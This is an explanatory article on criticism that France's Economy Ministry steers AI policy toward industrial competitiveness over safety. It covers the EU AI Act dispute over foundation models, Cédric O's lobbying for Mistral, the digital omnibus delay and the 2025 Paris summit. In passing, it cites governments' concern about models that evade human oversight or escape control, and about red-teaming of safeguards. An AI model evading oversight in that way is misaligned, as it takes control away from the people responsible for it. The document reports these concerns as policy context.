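# Criticism that French AI policy, led by the Ministry of Economy, puts industry ahead of safety

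## Who steers French AI policy and what the critics object to

France has had a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2018. The Ministry of Economy and Finance, known as Bercy, carries out much of it through its enterprise directorate, the Direction générale des Entreprises (DGE). Safety researchers, campaign groups and some foreign observers say this arrangement tilts French policy toward industry. In their view, the ministry puts competitiveness and national champions ahead of AI safety. National champions are domestic companies that the government backs to compete globally, which in AI means chiefly the model developer Mistral AI. The critics use "AI safety" to mean preventing severe harm from AI systems, including catastrophic misuse and loss of human control.

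The criticism took shape in late 2023, while European governments were negotiating the EU's AI Act. It came back around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and again over INESIA, the national evaluation institute that the government announced shortly before the summit. Different people made the disputed decisions, and some of them do not work at the Ministry of Economy.

### What Bercy controls

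The DGE exists to help businesses develop. According to its *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026), it has 674 staff at headquarters and 409 in the regions, and it works through subsidies, European negotiation, regulation, controls and labels. AI is one of many subjects it handles, along with steel, space launchers, tourism and the retirement of the copper telephone network.

The DGE's organisation chart and the one in its *Rapport d'activité 2024* both place the coordinator of the national AI strategy directly under the director-general, Thomas Courbe, along with PEReN, a unit of technical specialists who help French regulators examine digital services. The DGE's digital economy department also houses the secretariat of the Council for AI and Digital Affairs, as it did for the council's predecessor, the National Digital Council. The DGE describes the council as independent. Critics can fairly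 ask how independent it is when its secretariat works inside a directorate whose policies the council may have to judge, though an organisation chart is not enough to answer that.

Courbe writes in the 2024 report's editorial that the DGE steers the economic strand of the national AI strategy and represents France in European negotiations, where it tries to preserve the AI Act's original balance and give companies legal certainty. The DGE made its priority explicit that year by putting its AI chapter under a heading about developing AI "in the service of competitiveness".

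Courbe said in 2026 that Roland Lescure, the economy minister, and Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, defined the strategy that the DGE carries out. Le Hénanff's post is attached to the Economy Ministry, so political responsibility for AI also lies largely with that ministry.

Security is a partial exception, because the SGDSN, the Prime Minister's general secretariat for defence and national security, steers INESIA together with the DGE. President Emmanuel Macron sets the direction in public. He announced the third phase of the national strategy at the Paris summit, and the government filled in the details over the following months. Outsiders cannot easily see what his staff decide before such announcements.

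It is therefore accurate to say that Bercy, the Ministry of Economy, steers the economic strand of the strategy and much of France's work in Brussels. That description fits INESIA only loosely, and it fits the President's speeches even less.

### Who is to supervise the AI Act

Under the AI Act, each member state names the authorities that will enforce most of it. The French Economy Ministry presented its plan for these authorities on 9 September 2025. Bossi Malafosse (2025), in *AI Regulation*, explains that the plan follows the Act's categories: prohibited practices, systems with special transparency duties, and two groups of high-risk systems. Within each category, the authority that already knows the sector takes charge.

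The data protection authority, the CNIL, would oversee real-time biometric identification by the police and high-risk AI in recruitment and staff management. The senior defence and security officials of the Ministries of Economy and Ecological Transition would oversee AI in critical infrastructure. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and PEReN would lend technical experts to the other authorities.

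Two directorates of the Economy Ministry would coordinate the scheme. The consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate, the DGCCRF, would coordinate the authorities day to day and act as France's single point of contact. The DGE would handle "strategic coordination", a vague term. The ministry would thus coordinate the supervision but carry out only part of it, and the CNIL does not take orders from ministers. In September 2025 this was still a plan, which Parliament had to approve in a bill.

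The scheme matters less to the safety argument than it may seem, because it covers AI systems in particular uses, while the European AI Office in Brussels oversees general-purpose models. These large models can be used for many tasks and are the ones that worry safety researchers most.

### The commission of 2023–2024 and its view of risk

The idea of spreading supervision across many authorities had earlier support in France. In September 2023 the government set up an AI advisory commission led by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who later prepared the Paris summit as the President's envoy. After some 600 hearings, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, in *AI* (2024), made 25 recommendations costing about €27 billion over five years. It advised against concentrating enforcement of the AI Act in a single authority like a French "AI Safety Office", arguing that sector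 regulators would then never build up their own skills.

Opponents replied with a counter-report called *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"), a play on the title of the commission's report, *AI: Our Ambition for France*. They objected, among other things, that people with a stake in the industry wrote the commission's report and that they dismissed the gravest risks. Both objections can be checked against what the commission published.

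The first objection is based on the makeup of the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, which had fifteen members, including its co-chairs. Among them were Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI; Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta; Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind; and Cédric O, a former digital minister with ties to Mistral. The commission also included a trade unionist, Franca Salis-Madinier, as well as academics and public researchers. It charted its members' expertise under five headings, ranging from sovereignty and competitiveness to ethics, society and creation, but safety was not among them.

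It is harder to establish whether the membership influenced the conclusions. Members sat in a personal capacity, and the report records a majority consensus. Mistral stood to gain from several proposals, including a €10 billion investment fund and a tax credit for computing power used to train models. Google and Meta had less to gain from the report, which criticizes American dominance at length and calls for tougher competition policy. The membership shows whose experience informed the report, but it does not prove that any company dictated a recommendation.

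The first part of the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's report is titled "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it", and the chapter on whether people should be afraid of AI opens with "No". The commission wrote that today's AI will not bring about the end of humanity. Citing one study from RAND, an American research organisation, it judged that generative AI did not seem to make biological or chemical weapons easier to produce than an online search would. That judgement was about the models of the time and is little guide to later ones. The commission called existential threats hypothetical and wrote that they "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach to AI".

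The chapter also cites the wrong document. The commission recalls a 2023 declaration that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but its footnote points to "Pause Giant AI Experiments", the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in March of that year. That letter asked for a six-month halt in training the most powerful models. The sentence about extinction comes from a statement that the Center for AI Safety released two months later. The error does not damage the commission's argument, but it suggests that the drafters had not looked very closely at the people they were answering.

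The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's report does discuss extreme risk, so the charge that it ignores the subject goes too far. Its diagram of risks includes biosecurity, systemic accidents and "critical emergent behavior". The Commission calls for vigilance and says that France must be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to spot new dangers early. It also proposed a World AI Organization with the power to set binding standards, which is more than most governments were asking for at the time.

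The critics' case is stronger on the budget. The commission set aside €15 million over five years for evaluating AI systems, with the Economy Ministry in the lead. That is about one euro in every 1,800 of the plan, while semiconductors were to get €7.7 billion. Chip factories cost far more than test teams, so the ratio alone cannot measure concern for safety, and the plan had another €300 million for international governance. But €3 million a year is very little for a capacity the commission called essential.

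### Critics who want different things

People who say that France neglects safety can mean different things. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, wants international red lines and independent audits of the companies that build advanced models. Pause IA goes further and campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute takes a similar position. These groups fear a model that helps someone build a weapon, or that its makers cannot control.

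Watchdogs of corporate lobbying, such as Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels, are concerned with which companies meet with officials. They object to former ministers working for companies they dealt with in office, and to industry drafting its own rules. Publishing officials' meeting diaries and tightening the rules on conflicts of interest could satisfy many of their demands without slowing AI down.

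Rights groups such as La Quadrature du Net focus on the people subjected to AI by the state and employers. They oppose practices such as automated analysis of surveillance video and the scoring of welfare claimants, and the decisions they fight often come from the Interior Ministry or a benefits agency. Some of them consider talk of human extinction a distraction. CeSIA would welcome a bigger laboratory for testing advanced models, but such a laboratory would not help a claimant whom an algorithm has wrongly flagged.

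Members of Parliament also criticized the government in 2026, complaining that France depends too heavily on foreign AI. Unlike the safety groups, they wanted more industrial policy, and faster.

### The auditors' findings and the DGE's case

France's supreme audit institution, the Cour des comptes, reviewed the national AI strategy in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (November 2025). It put state spending in the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, at €1.3 billion and found that the government had tracked the money poorly. For 2023 to 2025, the state budgeted €1.1 billion, a third less than it had first announced. By 30 June 2025, with six months left, it had used only 35% of this funding.

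The auditors called the governance of the first phase a complex game among many actors, and found it still complex in the second, despite some improvements. This fits poorly with the view that one economic directorate is firmly in command, although a ministry can dominate a strategy's priorities and still have trouble starting its programmes.

The auditors at the Cour des comptes mainly criticised the state for doing too little to spread AI through companies, schools and public services, and did not side with the safety groups. They also credited the strategy with France's rise from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index in a year, and with the doubling of French AI start-ups since 2021 to more than 1,000. They found the industrial policy late and underspent. A ministry that put industry first could accept all of this criticism, because it concerns how the policy was carried out.

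Courbe made the DGE's case in May 2026 in *Maîtriser le numérique pour rester souverains*, an article on digital sovereignty. He argued that any digital dependence exposes France to major risks, since health, justice and defence all run on digital technology. He noted that several American technology companies were worth more than €1 trillion, and attributed Europe's lack of companies that size partly to a shortage of growth capital. He proposed building French and European champions and getting ordinary firms to use AI. The share of small and medium-sized firms using AI had risen from 5% in 2023 to 26% in 2025, and the DGE wants it to reach 50% by 2030.

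This programme does include safety. Courbe listed the security of AI first among four French priorities for the G7, whose digital track the DGE has steered since January 2026, and he pointed to INESIA's work on emerging risks. But he introduced INESIA while arguing that regulation can improve competitiveness, because trustworthy products sell and clear rules help European firms against larger rivals.

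The safety groups can accept that up to a point. It fails when a precaution would slow a French company down or reduce its market share without bringing it customers, because Courbe's article gives no rule for choosing between the precaution and the company's interests. He has a good answer for the members of Parliament who worry about dependence, but a shorter one for CeSIA.

### What the French public wants

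CeSIA claims that the public supports its position. Shortly before a G7 ministerial meeting at Bercy on 29 May 2026, it published a survey it had commissioned from the polling firm OpinionWay. According to CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, 8% of respondents wanted to accelerate AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it temporarily. Three in four feared losing control of some AI systems, and 62% thought that AI should be "oriented above all toward safety, rights and ethics", compared with 21% who chose "performance and innovation".

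CeSIA contrasted these numbers with Macron's promise at the Paris summit that France would accelerate, and with French support for delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems by nearly two years. This criticism extends beyond the DGE, because the President made the promise and the French government supported the delay, although the DGE negotiates in Brussels on the government's behalf.

The poll deserves some caution. A campaign group paid for it and wrote it up, and CeSIA's account omits the sample size, fieldwork dates and full questionnaire. The headline figures for speeding up and slowing down cover only half of the respondents, and the rest may have been content with the present pace or had no opinion. The 62% chose an option that combined safety with rights and ethics, so people worried about police cameras would have picked it along with people worried about engineered viruses.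 Respondents also had to choose between goals that Courbe, for one, says go together.

Even so, the direction of the result is believable, partly because the government's own French Artificial Intelligence Commission cited similar evidence. In a 2023 Ipsos survey for the insurer AXA, which the commission quoted, 68% of French respondents thought AI development should pause. The gap between 68% and 42% shows how much the wording matters. The commission attributed the 68% to the fear that every new technology arouses, and recommended public debates, "AI cafés" and training.

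## The fight over general-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI according to its use. Software that ranks job applicants would face strict requirements, while a spam filter would face almost none. This approach suited general-purpose models badly, because the same model can draft a letter, screen applicants or write malicious code, and its developer does not know in advance how a customer will use it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament decided that such models needed their own rules, and France became one of the main opponents of the rules Parliament wrote.

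### Parliament's rules and the three-country paper

Parliament's version, adopted in June 2023, used the term "foundation models". It would have required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights before releasing a model, test it with help from independent experts, and register it in an EU database.

By the autumn, Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council of member states, favoured a tiered scheme with the strictest duties for "high-impact" models. According to *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023), these models would have gone through red-teaming, which tests how easily someone can get around a model's safeguards, before release. Outside auditors would have examined the model and its data afterwards.

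The talks stalled on 10 November 2023, when Germany, France and Italy refused tighter rules for foundation models. About a week later, in a joint paper that leaked, the three governments instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, the codes would bind companies that signed up to them, and there would be no sanctions at first. Developers would also write "model cards" with basic information about their models. The governments argued that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", in a passage quoted by TechInformed.

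Bareis called this regulation-washing and asked how a rule could be mandatory with no means of enforcing it. That is slightly unfair, because the paper left room for sanctions later, but a developer could have avoided the code by not signing it. The timing was also awkward, because on 30 October the United States, which regulates technology fairly lightly, had ordered developers of foundation models to report their red-team results to the federal government. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a "historic failure".

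### Regulating the model or its uses

Mistral's Arthur Mensch argued against Parliament's rules in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Mensch compared a foundation model to an engine and to the programming language C. Governments ban malware written in C but not the language itself, and he saw nothing in the behaviour of language models that justified treating them differently.

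Safety researchers think the comparison between models and programming languages fails. A trained model, unlike a programming language, may contain knowledge of how to break into a hospital's network, and it can acquire such abilities in training whether or not the developer wanted them. Rules on uses also do little against people who intend harm, because they will not register as operators of high-risk systems. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall them. Mistral published its first models this way.

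Bareis added an economic objection. Thousands of smaller firms and public agencies build on a few foundation models, so a flaw in one model spreads to everyone who builds on it. If the law covers only uses, those firms bear the cost and liability for something they did not make and can barely inspect. This is a good argument against the three governments because they said they wanted to protect European companies, most of which are customers of model developers.

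Mensch later supplied some evidence for the other side. At a hearing on 12 May 2026, he told deputies under oath that Mistral's models could find all the software vulnerabilities credited to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He accused an American competitor of "marketing of fear" and said these abilities were rising predictably at every developer. If he is right, advanced models in general now have an ability that matters to national security, whatever customers buy them for. Mensch concluded that France needs its own models because it could not let Mythos scan the French army's code. A safety researcher could also conclude that someone should test such models before release.

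The argument for regulating uses of AI remains strong for many ordinary harms. Whether a hiring tool discriminates, for example, depends heavily on how an employer sets it up, and a test of the underlying model would miss much of that.

### What the December compromise kept

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. The lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) called it a major victory for the big technology companies. By its account, the deal removed most of the binding duties Parliament had proposed, such as checks on fundamental rights, and left transparency rules for general-purpose models. Only models above a threshold of computing power face heavier duties.

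The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in total. The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Engineers usually estimate the number of operations with a short formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

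Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to process the token and four to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 10 trillion training tokens (10^13) needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is 60% of the threshold. If the developer trains the same model on 20 trillion tokens, the total rises to about 1.2 × 10^25 and the heavier duties apply.

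Developers can calculate this figure before they start training, which makes the rule easy to apply. But the threshold is a crude guide to danger, because better training methods get more ability out of the same number of operations. A later model below the threshold can therefore be more capable than an earlier one above it. The Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models that fall below the threshold.

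According to Corporate Europe Observatory, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold in early 2024, so no European model was affected by it at that time. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable" for Mistral. Jonas Andrulis, head of the German developer Aleph Alpha, credited "significant improvements on the finish line".

France and its partners succeeded in reducing Parliament's rules but failed to replace them with codes. The November paper proposed codes without initial sanctions, whereas the final Act contains binding duties that the Commission can enforce with fines. Developers use the code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the law.

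### The charge against Cédric O

Much of the criticism of France's role concerns Cédric O, who advised the President and the Prime Minister on the digital economy from May 2017 to March 2019, then served as secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. In April 2023 he co-founded Mistral. He held his shares through his consulting firm, Nopeunteo, and advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. The company was fighting Parliament's rules during those months, and he also sat with Mensch on the government's AI commission.

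Corporate Europe Observatory calls O Mistral's main lobbyist and claims that the President listened to him. He helped start a June 2023 open letter in which 150 companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. The watchdog contrasts this with what he said as a minister at a New York conference in 2022: "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." It also reports that his Mistral shares had earned him €23 million, though this was probably their value on paper, as the company was less than a year old.

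The HATVP, the French ethics authority for public officials, had limited what O could do after leaving office. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, he could not lobby his former colleagues in government or own shares in technology companies. On 20 December 2023, less than two weeks after the Brussels deal, Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O in Parliament of swaying the French position and trying to weaken the Act (Sénat, 2023). She said that he had not declared Mistral to the HATVP, and that the authority had earlier opposed his recruitment by Atos, a French IT company.

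Her complaint was only partly about safety. She called O the best advocate of the American giants, pointed to American investment in Mistral, and ended by asking the government to protect the creative industries and the media. PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government’s Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023) also lists weak copyright protection among the senators' grievances.

Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister for digital affairs, whose post was attached to the Economy Ministry, replied for the government and rejected the claim that private interests had dictated France's position. He said the government had listened to everyone and been guided only by the general interest. He said that he and Bruno Le Maire, the economy minister, were defending European innovation because Europe had fallen behind the American platforms and needed to get ahead in AI. Barrot said only of O that preventing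 conflicts of interest was the HATVP's job, and he praised the authority's rigour. Morin-Desailly answered that Barrot was defending the indefensible. The exchange did not settle whether O had respected the authority's conditions.

O testified under oath on 13 May 2026 to a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, suggested that his position had shifted between his time in government and his time at Mistral. He replied that his positions had not changed "one iota" and offered to send her past quotations. He called the original Act very balanced and said the parts he objected to came in September 2023, when Europe first began to regulate a technology instead of its uses.

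His defence is more plausible than the New York quotation makes it seem. A minister could want more regulation in 2022, support a law on risky uses, and oppose a law on models a year later without contradicting himself. His dates are less convincing, because Parliament adopted its rules on foundation models in June 2023 and the open letter he helped start followed within weeks. The letter's attack on the Act was also much broader than his criticism in 2026.

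He also misdescribed the threshold, telling the Assemblée nationale that developers must seek authorisation above a certain level of training compute. The Act requires notification, not authorisation. He said the rule made no sense for small companies. When Chatelain asked which rules affect AI firms with one to ten employees, he answered that he did not know the whole subject. He would accept very strict duties for companies in risky fields or with large numbers of users. The deputies did not ask him about the value of his shares or the HATVP.

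### Mistral and Microsoft

In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and would distribute Mistral's models on its servers. The deal changed how critics saw Mistral's argument from the previous year that strict rules would prevent Europe from having a sovereign AI industry, because the company now had an American partner.

Corporate Europe Observatory reports that lobbying by Microsoft, Google and others faded toward the end of the negotiations, and that Mistral did the "dirty work" for them. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. The Commission separately said it would look into the two companies' partnership under competition law.

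In June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, partly confirmed the timing when he said that the talks with Mistral had taken "some months of work". Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that this places the talks in the same period as Mistral's lobbying. Officials therefore heard a case for European independence from a company that was negotiating with Microsoft. That does not make Mistral a front, because it had its own reasons to oppose the rules, and €15 million was a small sum for a company that had, by O's account, already raised several hundred million.

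At his hearing before the Assemblée nationale in May 2026, Mensch did not discuss O or the Microsoft deal, and the deputies did not ask. Speaking about regulation in general, he said new rules favour large companies because only they can absorb the cost, and American firms have far more lobbyists in Brussels, so "they are the ones who win". Mistral had five people working on compliance, which he called manageable but tiresome. They made up 0.5% of its 1,000 employees and also dealt with data protection and copyright law. That is a small burden for a company he said was worth €12 billion, but it does not show what Parliament's original version would have cost Mistral in 2023, when the company had 22 employees.

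### Whether lobbying moved the French position

The best evidence that industry influenced the AI Act is the access start-ups had to officials. Mistral met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, little more than two months after its founding. Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, also attended a dinner with Macron at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life, he had said something one week and seen the top of the state announce a decision based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory treats his remark as a sign of influence over the AI Act, but the passage it quotes does not identify the decision, which could have been about money.

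The lobbying is better documented in Germany. Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. The campaign group LobbyControl obtained the company's lobbying papers, in which it argued for regulating applications rather than models, a position the German government took up. Critics have published nothing as direct for France. Their evidence is a dinner, a well-connected former minister, and a government paper that closely matches what Mensch was saying that month.

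There are several reasons to think France would have resisted Parliament anyway. The Commission had planned in 2021 to regulate uses of AI, so the French government could oppose the new rules by defending the first draft. The DGE still describes its aim in Brussels as preserving the Act's original balance, which is nearly O's phrase. Italy signed the same paper, although Corporate Europe Observatory names no Italian developer behind Italy's position. And Barrot's argument about catching up with the American platforms was familiar French industrial policy.

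Macron's public statements do not settle whether the government's position on general-purpose models was meant to protect Mistral. Le Monde (2023) reported in October that he, Mistral and the business lobby Numeum had all warned about the risks of regulating these models. That was a month before the joint paper but six months after Mistral's founding. A French negotiating document from before April 2023 would be much more useful, because it would show what the government thought about these models before Mistral existed.

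O's career makes the two explanations hard to separate. He spent five years making French digital policy before he lobbied the people who continued it, so they may have agreed with him because he had helped form their views. Mistral's existence may also have influenced the government, apart from any lobbying. The Cour des comptes notes that at the start of 2023 France had only one company working on generative AI models. By autumn the government had a promising national champion, and rules that had looked like a problem for OpenAI and Google would also apply to a French company.

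The lobbying probably made the French position firmer and supplied some of its arguments, but there is no evidence that France would have accepted Parliament's rules without the lobbying. Critics can still object to O's role, because a conflict of interest is a problem whether or not it changes the outcome.

### From the Act to the digital omnibus

The rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. By then the argument had moved to the rules due in August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025, Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, backed a 12-month freeze on the high-risk rules. CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause* reports that she said companies needed time to adapt and that a pause would avoid legal uncertainty.

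The Commission published its proposal the next day, as part of a simplification package called the digital omnibus. According to the European Commission's *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2025), the technical standards companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules did not yet exist, and member states were late in naming their supervisors. France had also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them. The Commission expected savings of €297 million to €433 million. It did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the changes technical.

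French opinion was divided. France Digitale, which represents start-ups, thought the proposal would generally benefit them. Renaissance Numérique (2026), a think tank, urged lawmakers not to slow the regulation of AI, especially of high-risk systems. Morin-Desailly returned to the subject in a Senate report on the whole package, *L’omnibus numérique européen* (Morin-Desailly and Daniel, 2026), which describes the package as a risk to the protection of citizens' digital rights.

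The Senate published that report on 13 May 2026, the day O testified. On this question, his position was closer to the senator's than to the government's. He told the Assemblée nationale that he regretted the delay, particularly for children. His new company sells educational AI to parents, and he said the high-risk rules were bad for his business but should apply.

The European Parliament adopted the AI part of the omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Texte adopté du Parlement, 1ère lecture/lecture unique* (2026). It took effect on 27 July. The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the arrival of standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. The rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into products from 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, 2026). The delay for stand-alone systems is 16 months,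 four more than Le Hénanff had requested.

The omnibus did not suspend the whole Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the changes. People who worry mainly about the most powerful models, which that office oversees, lost little and may have gained. The delay hurts people whom employers or banks judge by algorithm.

In 2023, the French government argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the models themselves. Two years later, with the rules on models in force, it asked to postpone the rules on uses, which weakens that argument. Missing standards are a real reason for a delay, and a postponement is not a repeal. But critics can fairly point out that France has now sought relief from both kinds of rule, each time citing the needs of companies.

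France's influence on the omnibus is uncertain. Le Hénanff spoke only a day before the Commission published its text, so her speech cannot have shaped it, though French officials may have pressed for a delay earlier. The Cour des comptes wrote in November 2025 that France was "no stranger" to the acceleration of European AI policy that year. The auditors were mostly describing investment, including a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, though critics could read the remark as an admission. They also noted a growing awareness that Europe's rules needed simplifying, but did not attribute it to France. They partly credited the change of course to the European Court of Auditors, which had criticised the Commission in 2024 for poor coordination with member states and weak monitoring of its AI investments.

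## The 2025 Paris summit and its shift from safety to investment

France hosted the third in a series of international AI summits in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, between the AI Act negotiations and the digital omnibus. The British government had started the series to discuss the dangers of the most advanced models, and critics accuse France of turning it into a showcase for French industry. The accusation is easier to check because governments and companies had promised at the first two summits what they would bring to Paris.

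### What Bletchley and Seoul left for Paris

The first summit met in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which the EU and 28 countries, including France, the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They worried about deliberate misuse and about models that humans could not control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

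The British government also commissioned a scientific report on these risks from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several countries and companies agreed that states should test new models before release. Participants left more ambitious ideas to the next summits, in South Korea and France. These included making companies' voluntary promises legally binding and requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it.

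In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries, including France, went further in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it helped someone make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

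Sixteen companies, including Mistral, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the document archive AGORA reproduces. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit, explaining which risks it would consider intolerable, how it would test for them, and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below its own limits.

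None of this was legally binding. But it gave Paris an agenda: proposals on thresholds, the companies' frameworks and Bengio's finished report.

### How France changed the event

In Seoul in May 2024, ministers already called the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". France had therefore dropped "safety" from the name before Donald Trump's re-election that November, so his re-election cannot explain the change. South Korea had also begun to widen the agenda by adding innovation and inclusivity to safety.

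The French organisers arranged the Paris summit around five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was part of the trust theme. France wanted to broaden the discussion "beyond risks", according to the Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères' *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025). CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, a commentary from an American think tank, reports that more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, compared with about 150 people at Bletchley.

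Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, had co-chaired the government's AI commission. Five days before the summit opened, she told deputies that it had a clear economic objective, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. Her opening remarks to them, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), covered health, industry, climate, education, jobs and energy, but not the severe risks that ministers had discussed in Seoul.

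Bouverot dismissed existential risks as "science fiction", according to *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. She was milder when she spoke to the deputies, saying that the more people experiment with AI, the more they see that it is not science fiction but a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks. The phrase was also part of the summit's messaging. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence and security think tank RUSI.

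Safety had a larger place in the preparations. Henri Verdier of the French Foreign Ministry and Abhishek Singh of India's electronics ministry led a working group on governance, which met for seven months and included 29 states, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. Singh and Verdier write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group mapped safety frameworks, among other subjects.

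Little safety work reached the summit's main programme. Bengio and about 100 other experts published the International AI Safety Report shortly before the summit, and the organisers gave it a side event in what Transformer calls a back room. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gives the same account in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, and adds that participants hastily booked hotels around Paris to present company safety frameworks and research on security threats. CSIS found that many of the companies had kept their promise to publish a framework, but none presented theirs at the summit itself.

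Mistral had not kept its promise. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford welcomed new commitments from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, but found no framework from Mistral and complained that nobody seemed to care. Mistral's failure is more awkward for France than the missing thresholds, for which all 27 governments in Seoul shared responsibility. France could have pressed its own national champion about the deadline it had accepted without needing agreement from Washington or Beijing.

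### The €109 billion

The day before the summit opened, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in France. The money is private, and most of it is for data centres, according to the Cour des comptes. It is therefore hardly comparable to the state's budget for its AI strategy from 2023 to 2025, which was about a hundredth of that sum.

MGX, an Emirati investment fund, pledged €50 billion for a campus with a data centre of up to one gigawatt. Amazon pledged €6 billion, and the Canadian investor Brookfield and the British company Fluidstack were also to invest. Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI and digital affairs, told deputies in March 2025 that the projects totalled three or four gigawatts. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025) also records her saying that France had 35 sites available for data centres.

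Wildeford pointed out that nobody had said how the investors would spend the money or over how many years. He still thought the investment was good for France and for competition, and he preferred data centres in France to ones in China or the Emirates.

Arnaud Le Gall, a deputy from the left-wing La France insoumise, told Chappaz that announcing €109 billion with only a small role for the state was not a strategy. He also worried that the Emirati fund had a stake in Stargate, the American data centre project led by OpenAI. She replied that France needed the computing power and should not dwell on who was paying for it. Her answer was practical, but French ministers had opposed strict rules on models partly in the name of technological independence, and now one foreign fund was to supply nearly half the investment.

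In a written question to the government, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, the deputy Antoine Valentin later contrasted the €109 billion with the auditors' finding that France had neglected several priorities of its national strategy. He also mentioned a further €655 million that the government announced in June 2026 through its France 2030 investment plan.

The €109 billion announcement shows what Macron wanted people to remember about the summit. The money did not come out of a safety budget, and data centre investors would probably not have paid for model testing instead.

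### What the leaders signed

The final statement of the AI Action Summit used the word "risks" once, in a promise to keep addressing the risks of AI "to information integrity". It praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there. It did not mention catastrophic harm, loss of control, weapons or cyberattacks, and it proposed no thresholds. It also did not mention Bengio's report, although it welcomed a planned UN scientific panel on AI.

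The Paris statement says that AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" and that its benefits depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". It also covers subjects that the 2023 Bletchley Declaration barely mentioned, such as energy use and market concentration. But the Bletchley Declaration was much more informative about which dangers governments took seriously.

The organisers had settled the wording of the summit statement before the leaders arrived. All EU member states had endorsed it by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Transformer reports that the final version was identical to a draft it had leaked the previous week.

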